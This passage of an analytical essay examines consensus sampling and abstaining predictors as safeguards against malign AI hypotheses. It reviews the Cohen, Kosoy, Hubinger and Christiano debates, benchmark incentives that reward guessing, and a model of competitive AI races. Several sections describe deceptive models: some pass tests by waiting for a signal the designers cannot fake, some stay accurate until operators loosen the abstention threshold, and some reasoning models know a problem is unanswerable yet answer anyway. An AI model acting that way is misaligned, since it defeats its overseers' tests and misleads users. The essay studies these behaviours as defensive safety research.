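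This problem is more serious for new work than low coverage alone suggests. Consensus sampling doesn't learn, so the genius gains nothing from having been right before. The algorithm also measures how likely each model is to write an answer, not whether the model would accept the answer if shown it. Two models might be able to check a proof easily that neither would find in a million attempts, but their low probabilities of writing it would still block it.

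*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and its results give some idea of the potential loss. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Like consensus sampling, a majority vote overrules the only model that is right, though the two methods are different. Relying on the best model instead of the vote would have required knowing in advance which model that was and having reason to trust it.

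### Ways to raise the overlap

Shorter answers are the easiest way to reduce abstention. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, their overlap is 0.9, and with *s* = 1 two tries reduce abstention to 1%. Kalai and colleagues also expect substantial overlap on other tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. This matters for new tasks because some discoveries can be written in a few symbols. Two models might write very different essays about a disease but name the same compound.

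However, the algorithm needs the probability of the short answer. If a model reasons at length before answering, that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to the answer, and there are usually too many to add up. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem with an image generator that builds each picture in many small steps, so they had to apply their rule to the whole sequence of steps instead of the finished picture.

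Kalai and colleagues' other proposals mostly rely on a small model that is probably too weak to hide anything harmful in its output. Large models could give it short hints and then check its work. Developers could also train large models to stay close to the small one while meeting other goals, or sample answers from the small model and keep only the valid ones, such as correct proofs of a theorem. But repeatedly sampling the small model until it writes a correct proof could take a billion attempts. Kalai and colleagues present these proposals as research directions and haven't tested them.

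A more direct option is to relax the acceptance rule by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^*L*, up to a maximum of one. This can make each try up to 2^*L* times as likely to succeed, but it also multiplies the risk bound by 2^*L*. The higher bound may be acceptable because a malicious model may not be able to predict what the safe models would write, so in practice it could be unable to exploit the looser rule.

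Vyas and colleagues had some success with a very loose rule of this kind. They trained an image generator on data that included many copies of two pictures, then rejected any output whose probability under the generator was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times its probability under a model trained on only part of the data. This removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images drawn afterwards copied either picture. But the generator had memorized the pictures by accident, and a malicious model with access to the limit might keep its outputs within it.

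### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argues that abstention is unacceptable for ordinary work such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, and proposes a version that always answers, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The algorithm makes the same *R* tries but keeps the rejected answers. If every try fails, it shortlists up to *s* of the answers that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the probabilities from the models that give that answer the highest probabilities, then returns the answer with the highest total.

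The risk bound gains a second term:

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The first factor in the new term is the old abstention rate. The paper treats the term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as *R* grows, but how fast it shrinks depends on *Z*. With *Z* at 0.1, it takes 197 tries to bring the factor below one in a billion. For the two models with 500-token answers, it takes more than 3,000, and after ten tries the factor is still about 0.94. The proof gives no useful limit on ρ. The algorithm therefore replaces abstention with an assumption that a majority of the models are safe and overlap substantially. Where the original would nearly always abstain, the bound allows almost any level of risk.

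The paper's experiments built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models and simulated the unsafe ones by altering those probabilities. The main measure was the "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, the safe rate was 20% with the original algorithm and 83% with the new one. Abstentions count against the safe rate, which makes the original algorithm look less safe than it was.

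| Outcome | Original | Reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

The new algorithm gave four times as many answers from safe models, but also more than twice as many from unsafe ones. When the unsafe models colluded, their share of the outcomes rose to 32% with the new algorithm and 16% with the original. An answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, so these figures don't measure harm directly. The new version is more useful for a user who can tolerate occasional bad answers, but for harms where one bad answer is too many, it loses the protection that abstention was meant to provide. The paper also describes a compromise that, after *R* failures, flips a coin to decide whether to answer or abstain.

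### Models that agree on a wrong answer

All these bounds compare the combined system with its safe models, so they offer no protection against mistakes that the safe models share. Such mistakes are common. In the Colombian law test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement between models that were both wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two wrong models would agree a third of the time by chance, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore abstain less without their agreement becoming stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

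Before choosing which models to combine, a developer could test how often they are wrong in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one such measure, which takes five answers from each of two models and counts how often a pair of answers is wrong in the same way.

Letting the models discuss a question first can create false agreement. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), models debated 1,963 questions on which they had initially disagreed and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of them (24%). Consensus sampling avoids this problem because its models never receive each other's reasoning.

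Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical question-answering system that takes eight answers from a single model and looks up evidence if they differ. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%) and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, they agreed on 29% of questions and were wrong on 79% of those. Agreement among eight answers from one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight separately trained models, so these rates don't carry over directly to such a group. But they contradict the assumption that hard questions will reliably produce disagreement.

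Disagreement still predicted errors. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed immediately to 58.2% when agreement took four rounds. This supports abstaining when answers initially disagree, but a system would need another way to catch wrong answers that agree immediately.

Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous answers with evidence for the alternatives. Across three sets of questions, this changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The evidence was necessary, since just telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 MedQA answers.

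They then combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a threshold for abstaining. With the error rate capped at 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9% of those wrong. With more questions to calibrate the threshold, it could answer 89% under the same cap. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. A hospital could calibrate the system on its usual patients, but it would have no calibration questions for the first cases of an unknown disease.

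## The computing cost of keeping many hypotheses

A consensus predictor has to run all of its hypotheses to find out whether they agree, even if it never defers. If the top set contains 100 neural networks of the same size, each prediction takes about 100 times as much computing as a prediction from one of them. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls this slowdown the least of the method's problems. Unlike deferral, though, the slowdown affects routine decisions as much as new ones.

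The parameter α limits how many hypotheses the system might have to run. The hypothesis ranked *N*th has no more weight than any of those above it, so it has at most 1/*N* of the combined weight of the top *N*. It joins the top set only if that share is at least α, so the set can hold at most 1/α hypotheses. This limit is 10,000 when α is 10⁻⁴ and 100 trillion when α is 10⁻¹⁴. Lowering α to help keep the true hypothesis in the top set also raises the maximum computation a prediction can require.

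### How many training runs would be enough

Demski estimates the slowdown from the chance that a single training run produces a safe system. If the chance is 10%, the predictor needs about 10 runs, and if it is 0.01%, about 10,000. These numbers give one safe run on average, which leaves a substantial chance of having none. If each run is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

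chance that at least one of *N* runs is safe = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance that a run is safe | Runs for one safe run on average | Chance of at least one safe run | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% | about 46,000 |

Demski thinks the runs are probably far from independent, because most of the uncertainty is about the training method they all share. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method never produces a safe network and a 50% chance that it does so one time in five. A single run still has a 10% chance of being safe, but the chance that ten runs include a safe one is now 45%, and no number of runs can raise it above 50%. If the method produces a safe network either always or never, extra runs don't improve the chance of getting one.

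The safe network also has to predict as well as the malign ones, or it will lose weight and drop out of the top set. If one run in ten is safe and only one safe run in ten is accurate enough, each run has a 1% chance of being both. A developer who wants 99% confidence of getting at least one such run then needs 459 runs, instead of the 44 needed if safety alone were enough.

Demski took this requirement to its extreme by supposing that the predictor needs an exact copy of Demski's own brain. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible brains, and running them all would take 10¹⁰⁰ times the processing power of running one. Cohen had assumed that the true hypothesis is among those the predictor considers. He called this assumption realistic in theory, but did not think anyone could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.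 He also thought that training a language model from 10¹⁰⁰ starting points would be unnecessary and not much help.

### Keeping the runners-up

Cohen responded to the slowdown argument by arguing that any method that selects the best hypothesis must already have examined many others. A search that compares 10,000 candidates has also evaluated the second-best and the hundredth-best, so a consensus predictor only has to keep them. Cohen regarded this search as the vast majority of the work in learning. He also argued that a consensus predictor can take the same shortcuts as a predictor that keeps only the best hypothesis. For example, either could update its weights only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which would mean 20 updates in the first million steps.

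Demski agreed that the consensus rule is no slower than an ideal method for finding the most probable hypothesis, but replied that deep learning doesn't use such a method. Its standard training method, gradient descent, keeps a single network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. It never compares the network with a list of alternatives, so there are no next-best hypotheses to keep.

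Earlier versions of the same network would be the closest substitutes, but Demski thought they would make a poor group. They are so similar that their agreement would be weak evidence, and the oldest are inaccurate enough to cause pointless disagreements. Research on how networks learn also suggests that if the finished network contains a malign structure, earlier versions contain its precursors. A developer would therefore need to train *N* networks separately, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction by *N*.

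Demski acknowledged that some hypotheses are simple enough for a system to check whether they agree without running each one. The loan officer's rule is an example. Infinitely many cut-offs may fit the record, but they all approve any request below the largest loan approved so far and refuse any request above the smallest loan refused. The system only has to store those two amounts. Demski thought finding a similar shortcut for deep learning would be rather difficult.

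In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) describe Bayesian learning with modern models as computationally challenging, because it means approximating a probability distribution over a very large number of parameters. To make this more manageable, they released a software library designed for large models and large datasets. Their experiments included using the uncertainty of Llama 3, an open language model, to detect inputs unlike its training data.

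Sharing parts of a network would reduce the computation needed to run several hypotheses. If ten hypotheses use the same first nine-tenths of a network and differ only in the last tenth, the system can run the shared part once, so all ten take 1.9 times the computation of one network instead of ten times. But if the shared part causes a malign prediction, all ten hypotheses may make it, so sharing could remove the independence that the extra hypotheses were meant to provide.

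### Searches that find only one hypothesis

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued that efficient algorithms in general are likely to run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, Kosoy's abstaining algorithm would need up to about ε/δ times as much computation for each prediction. This ratio, which also limits the number of questions the algorithm asks, is roughly the number of malign hypotheses that could have at least as much weight as the true one. In the earlier worked example the ratio was 1,024, so a prediction could take about a thousand times the usual computation.

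The system may need this extra computation for much longer than it needs to ask questions. One answer from the demonstrator can eliminate a malign hypothesis, but the system has to keep running that hypothesis until it makes its false prediction. If ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, as Christiano feared it might be, no computer could finish even one prediction by running the hypotheses separately.

Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses without running every possible one. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy had various ideas but nothing near a solution. One idea was to train a second model to make the opposite of each prediction, then compare how quickly the two models learned or how large their parameters were. Kosoy added that the search doesn't have to find every hypothesis, as long as it never misses the true one.

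The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a similar objection. He expected that, for almost any amount of computing power, developers would get more out of gradient descent than out of a method that tracks a large number of hypotheses, so faster computers alone would not make the consensus rule competitive. He also thought it would be very difficult to get the *N* most probable hypotheses from a method that finds only one.

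Kosoy suggested starting from different random parameters or adding noise during training. Hubinger replied that there was strong evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly, and that larger networks are likely to be even more similar. If so, 100 training runs could take 100 times as much computation as one and add little protection.

Cohen doubted that a system could be generally intelligent if it stopped looking after finding one adequate hypothesis. Even understanding an ambiguous remark means considering two interpretations and perhaps asking which is right. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent can't do science directly, but thought it could produce an agent that does, much as evolution produced people. Cohen answered that such an agent would internally consider many hypotheses, including any that a person could think of.

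On this view, one large network may already contain the group of hypotheses that the consensus rule needs. Demski asked how anyone would check whether the hypotheses agreed. Cohen had no method, but he called extracting diverse hypotheses from a network a clear problem that might be solvable, and said ten hours of failed attempts would not be enough to give up on it. Demski replied that people he knew had thought about the consensus rule for much longer than that before concluding it was unproductive.

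### Why a competitive abstaining algorithm might exist

Kosoy argued that a predictor that is both competitive and able to abstain must exist, even if nobody knows how to write it. If a competitive predictor makes a malign prediction, the falsehood is deliberate, so the predictor's computation must contain the information that the prediction is false. It must also contain the information that more than one hypothesis fits the data. Another competitive algorithm could therefore use this information to abstain. It could form its beliefs the way the malign hypothesis does, but predict only when it is confident enough.

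This would avoid the ε/δ multiplier, because a single system would detect the ambiguity without running every hypothesis. However, the argument applies only to deliberate errors. If a system is unintentionally wrong about a new disease, it may contain no information that the prediction is false. The argument also puts no limit on how often the new algorithm would abstain.

Hubinger first objected that a training process needn't understand what it produces, just as evolution can create a deceptive animal without any concept of deception. Kosoy answered that if evolution produces a mind that makes predictions, that mind and its knowledge are part of the evolving system. A search powerful enough to find the malign mind should also be able to find an abstaining one that uses the same knowledge.

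Hubinger thought the abstaining version would be harder for gradient descent to find. A network doesn't have to store a plan for deceiving people. It might store only a simple goal and a general ability to devise strategies, and work out the deception when it runs. He illustrated this with two agents that plan in the same way but have different goals:

length of aligned agent − length of deceptive agent ≈ length of aligned goal − length of deceptive goal.

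Almost any goal could lead a deceptive agent to behave well during training, so its goal can be very short to describe. An honest agent has to contain the full goal its designers intended. If that takes 100 extra bits, a prior that halves an agent's weight for each bit favours the deceptive agent by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Kosoy replied that the goal here is short, because it only requires the system to predict accurately or abstain. Kosoy accepted that Hubinger's model explains why an agent might change its behaviour when its circumstances change, but proposed a form of training in which the circumstances stay the same.

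### Training on synthetic worlds

Kosoy's proposal is to train one predictor on artificial worlds generated at random, for instance by short programs with limited computing time. The designers know the true probabilities in these worlds, so they can score every prediction. Abstaining earns zero. With *c* and *s* as small positive numbers, a prediction earns

1 − (1 − *c*) × (largest value, over all outcomes, of (predicted probability + *s*) ÷ (true probability + *s*)).

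Suppose *c* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.01. A perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the predictor is certain of an outcome that has no chance of happening, the ratio is 1.01 ÷ 0.01, or 101, and the predictor loses 89.9. One such error cancels about 900 perfect predictions. When a mistake would be this bad, the predictor should therefore abstain unless it is at least 99.9% sure. Kosoy did not think this formula was quite right, but expected something like it to work.

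The predictor would learn from these worlds how to judge its own uncertainty before learning anything about the real one. Kosoy argued that a learning method powerful enough to produce superintelligence should be powerful enough to find such a predictor. A false prediction in an artificial world harms nobody, and a malign part of the predictor would have almost no information about the real world it might try to influence. After training, the system would need to run only one predictor.

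Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees that the trained predictor would pursue this reward. The consensus rule keeps many hypotheses so that the true one can block a false prediction, but a single predictor has no such check. Kosoy answered that the designers could compare the predictor's score with the best possible score and with the score for always abstaining. If the predictor made almost no false predictions across a huge number of artificial worlds, it should rarely make them in the real one.

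Hubinger thought a deceptive predictor could pass these tests by waiting for a signal that its designers can't fake. His example was the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The predictor could easily check the factors if it received them, but the designers couldn't include them in a test. Kosoy agreed that tests can't find failures that are exponentially rare, but thought making failure very unlikely would be enough. If the predictor runs in *n* artificial worlds for as long as it will be deployed, the chance of failure should be roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

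The testing could still take an enormous amount of computation. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below one in a million, the designers would need about three million runs without a failure. For a predictor meant to work for ten years, those runs would simulate 30 million years of operation. Kosoy described the amount of computation as prohibitive, though not exponentially so, and hoped for a method that needs less.

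Hubinger also doubted that a predictor trained this way would be competitive. Successful networks have designs suited to real-world data, and he expected later training on real data to outweigh whatever the predictor had learned from artificial worlds. Kosoy replied that deep learning works well with plentiful data, and designers can generate as much artificial data as they like. Deep learning could therefore use artificial data to discover a method that learns from much less data. If the real world has a property that matters for learning, the designers could build it into the artificial worlds.

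Hubinger and Kosoy's main disagreement was over whether the predictor could tell when training had ended. Hubinger thought any competitive system would need access to real information, such as text from the internet, which would reveal the date and perhaps whether anyone had factored RSA-2048. Kosoy replied by assuming realizability, which here means that the training distribution includes the real world among its possible worlds. The predictor would then have no reason to treat the real world differently from an artificial one. Kosoy argued that Hubinger was really disputing this assumption, which Cohen's theorem also needs, rather than the use of deep learning. The discussion ended with Hubinger agreeing that the difficulty lay in the assumption and saying he would seriously question whether it applied in practice.

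Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee may provide little protection. Kosoy noted that it depends on how much probability the training distribution gives to the real world. Suppose the average chance of failure across all possible worlds is one in a million, and the distribution gives the real world the same probability. The predictor could then be certain to fail in the real world and safe in all the others.

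### Competitiveness in the limit

Several of these arguments establish safety or good performance only after unlimited time or with unlimited computing. Christiano objected to this in discussing an earlier proposal of Cohen's, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). It describes an agent confined to a closed room with a human operator, and its main results concern the agent's behaviour in the limit. Christiano argued that anyone who analyses safety in the limit should also analyse competitiveness in the limit. If an algorithm becomes safe only as its computing needs become hopelessly impractical, its safety in the limit is a poor guide to how it would behave with a realistic amount of computing.

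Removing the limit on computing also makes other safe options available. Christiano asked why someone with an excellent model of physics and no limit on computing wouldn't simulate a person and give the simulation a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen replied that his agent would surpass people long before it could simulate anyone perfectly. He also said that he measured competitiveness by usefulness per unit of computation.

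Christiano pointed out that the agent chooses its plan by considering every possible sequence of actions. For 40 successive choices between two actions, there are about a trillion sequences. Christiano doubted that the agent would be smarter than an equally large group of people, who could carry out the same search together but would probably find a better approach. Cohen expected a practical version to search only some of the sequences, and said that researchers would have to check whether each approximation made the agent unsafe.

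Christiano's test is also useful for the consensus rule, because the rule's two main drawbacks, deferrals and extra computation, can change differently over time. Cohen's theorem ensures that the chance of deferring falls towards zero. But as Cohen noted in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the number of hypotheses in the top set won't necessarily fall, even though their predictions eventually agree. In the travel-agent example, the set can shrink to a single hypothesis, which requires no extra computation. With a broader collection, the predictor might go for years without deferring and still have to run thousands of hypotheses before every decision.

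## Whether competition would lower the abstention threshold

The consensus rule's main drawbacks are how much computation it needs and how often it defers. Raising α reduces both, because a smaller top set has fewer hypotheses to run and fewer that can disagree. Developers could make this change by editing one setting. Whether they would depends on how much they lose from a wrong answer compared with no answer.

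### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If a system's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns an average of

*p* − λ × (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 9, the system should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. With λ at 1, the threshold is 50%. With λ at 0, the system should always answer, because even a wild guess may be right.

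A developer's λ can be much lower than its customers'. Customers see a refusal at once but may discover a wrong answer months later or never. Suppose the developer loses 9 points when a customer notices a wrong answer and gains 1 point when the customer takes it for a right one. If customers notice one error in ten, a wrong answer scores an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points. Abstaining also scores zero, so the developer never gains by abstaining. If refusals annoy customers even slightly, the developer does best with a system that answers everything.

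Expert customers miss errors too. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had AI literacy training.

The consensus rule, by contrast, behaves as if λ were very large. Suppose a hypothesis with 99.99% of the weight assigns probability 1 to action 1, and a hypothesis with the other 0.01% assigns probability 1 to action 2. An averaging predictor would give action 1 a probability of 99.99%, so abstaining would make sense only if λ were above 9,999. A consensus predictor with α at 0.0001 would always defer. A single disagreeing hypothesis that barely makes it into the top set can cause the system to defer when only a λ of about 1/α would justify it. At the travel agent's α of 10⁻¹⁴, λ would have to be about 100 trillion.

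A penalty that large may be reasonable for a decision that could kill millions of people, but it is far too large for a restaurant recommendation. A developer could therefore reasonably raise α for ordinary work. But a single setting may govern both kinds of decision, and the ordinary ones produce nearly all of the complaints.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Developers also compete on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

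Marking answers only as right or wrong sets λ to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the system believes about the question. Someone who doesn't know a person's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply the scoring formula to the published percentages.

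| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. With any error penalty λ above about 0.04, the newer model scores higher. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based only on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. But developers don't always follow that incentive, since OpenAI's newer model is more cautious and the company released it despite its lower accuracy.

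A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the incentive more directly. It gave four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then repeated the test with a simple check. Each model wrote two independent answers, then gave the first if it judged them consistent and abstained otherwise. The error rates below are each model's accuracy minus its score at λ = 1, and the last column gives the λ above which the check improves the score.

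| Model | Right, without and with check | Wrong, without and with check | Check pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.30 |

The check is a weaker version of the consensus rule, since it only requires two answers from one model to agree. It lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it, but a developer whose customers mind a wrong answer at least 0.6 times as much as they value a right one would adopt it for all four models.

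### What measurements of abstention show

If competition rewards guessing, training for higher scores should make models abstain less. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for the weight.

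On questions that called for abstention, two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

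Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Across models saved at successive stages of training, abstention generally improved when the models learned from examples and from human preferences, then got worse when they learned from rewards for verifiably correct answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains that such rewards can worsen abstention if any reply without the right number gets zero reward, because a model can then get a reward by guessing but not by declining to answer. Training therefore favors guessing, and the model can keep guessing on tasks where declining would be correct.

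A prompt can partly reverse the damage. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one describing situations in which a model should not answer, and it increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals. But they doubted that a prompt could fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

Newer models score much higher on a benchmark that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1 and abstaining doesn't change the score. The best model in the original paper scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

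Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest accuracy, at 68%. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the remaining third or so. A customer would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon on these questions if λ were above about 0.54. At λ = 9, its score would still be positive, while Claude Fable 5.1's would be far below zero.

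A major developer has a model that leaves more than a third of hard questions without a full answer, and that restraint put it at the top of a public leaderboard. This is good evidence against the claim that competition must eliminate abstention. But λ is only 1 on that leaderboard, and the questions all have known answers. A low hallucination rate can also mean little by itself. On the earlier leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, so a model can do well by refusing nearly everything.

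A model can also abstain often without following a strict threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a threshold and asked the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below it. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased the rate.

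Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but the threshold still had almost no effect on their choices. The larger commercial models in the 2026 SimpleQA study did abstain more when the stated penalty rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by never answering.

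Training can tie abstention more closely to the stakes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts in which one sentence conveyed the reward for abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8. Users can change that sentence to make the model more cautious, or to get fewer refusals if they dislike them.

Nearly all of these systems abstain when a single model isn't confident enough, rather than when hypotheses disagree, so an honest hypothesis can't force them to abstain. The results show how developers respond to incentives for and against abstaining, but not what would happen to α. The closest commercial case remains Waymo's planned update after the San Francisco power cut, and even that combined better information with fewer requests for help.

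### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to analyse this kind of pressure on teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

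A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

For a consensus predictor, the safety level can represent how strict the abstention threshold is. At level 1, α would be low enough to keep the honest hypothesis in the top set, and at level 0, the system would never abstain when it should.

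Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up therefore gains by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, which limits what the leader can afford:

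leader's safety level = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity.

More competitors make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. But if μ is 5 and *e* is still 1, all five choose complete safety, because differences in capability matter much more than the speed gained by cutting safety.

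Knowing more can also increase the danger. In the two-team case with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know nothing about their capabilities. It rises to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that learns it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has less room for caution. Public leaderboards show teams how they compare with their rivals.

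The model fits best when one winner takes everything and any added safety reduces speed. Neither condition has to hold for an abstaining predictor. Several AI companies can sell to different customers, so the second-best can still do good business. On work with plenty of precedent, a strict threshold may cause few deferrals and leave a rival little chance to win customers by deferring less.

In other ways, the model is too optimistic. It assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, but a company may bear only a small part of the harm. It also assumes that teams know how dangerous it is to reduce safety. But people who have studied malign hypotheses disagree about whether they would arise in practice, and a developer who thinks they wouldn't will see a very low α as a waste.

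### Abandoning the imitator

A developer could also drop the consensus predictor altogether. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, warned in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that people would abandon imitation if any other approach produced superhuman results. This objection would apply even if the predictor never deferred, because an imitation of a doctor cannot prescribe a treatment that the doctor would never think of, at any value of α.

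Suppose a human's decisions are worth 1 unit each and an unrestricted system's are worth 3. A perfect imitator of the human that never defers would produce a third of the unrestricted system's value. A developer using the imitator would therefore gain little by making it defer less often and much more by switching to the unrestricted system. In the race model, the imitator's capability would have an upper limit, so a team that used only imitators might never become the leader, whose choice of safety level is the one that matters.

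The limit applies to individual decisions, so an imitator might still be much faster and cheaper than its demonstrator. A company that can't hire enough good doctors might pay a lot for software that only matches them. Shimi also thought amplification might make the method competitive by combining many imitators to work on a problem that none could solve alone, but worried that small errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

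Cohen replied that intelligent action consists of prediction and planning, and the consensus rule is a method for prediction. In theory, a planner could use safe predictions to find actions that no human would have chosen. Cohen pointed to an earlier agent that made predictions in a similar way, but acknowledged that its proofs did not include the finite limits on error that he and his colleagues had proved for the imitator. A developer who switched to such an agent to stay competitive would therefore give up part of the guarantee.

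### Waiting for α to rise

Raising α could do much more harm than the usual commercial trade-off between speed and quality. As Cohen pointed out in the same discussion, a malign hypothesis that can't get a false prediction past the current rule may keep predicting accurately in case the operators "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query".

The hypothesis loses nothing by waiting, because its weight relative to the honest one doesn't change while their predictions match. It can also estimate roughly how strict the operators are, because the system learns only from the demonstrator's answers, so the record that each hypothesis has to predict shows when the system asked for help.

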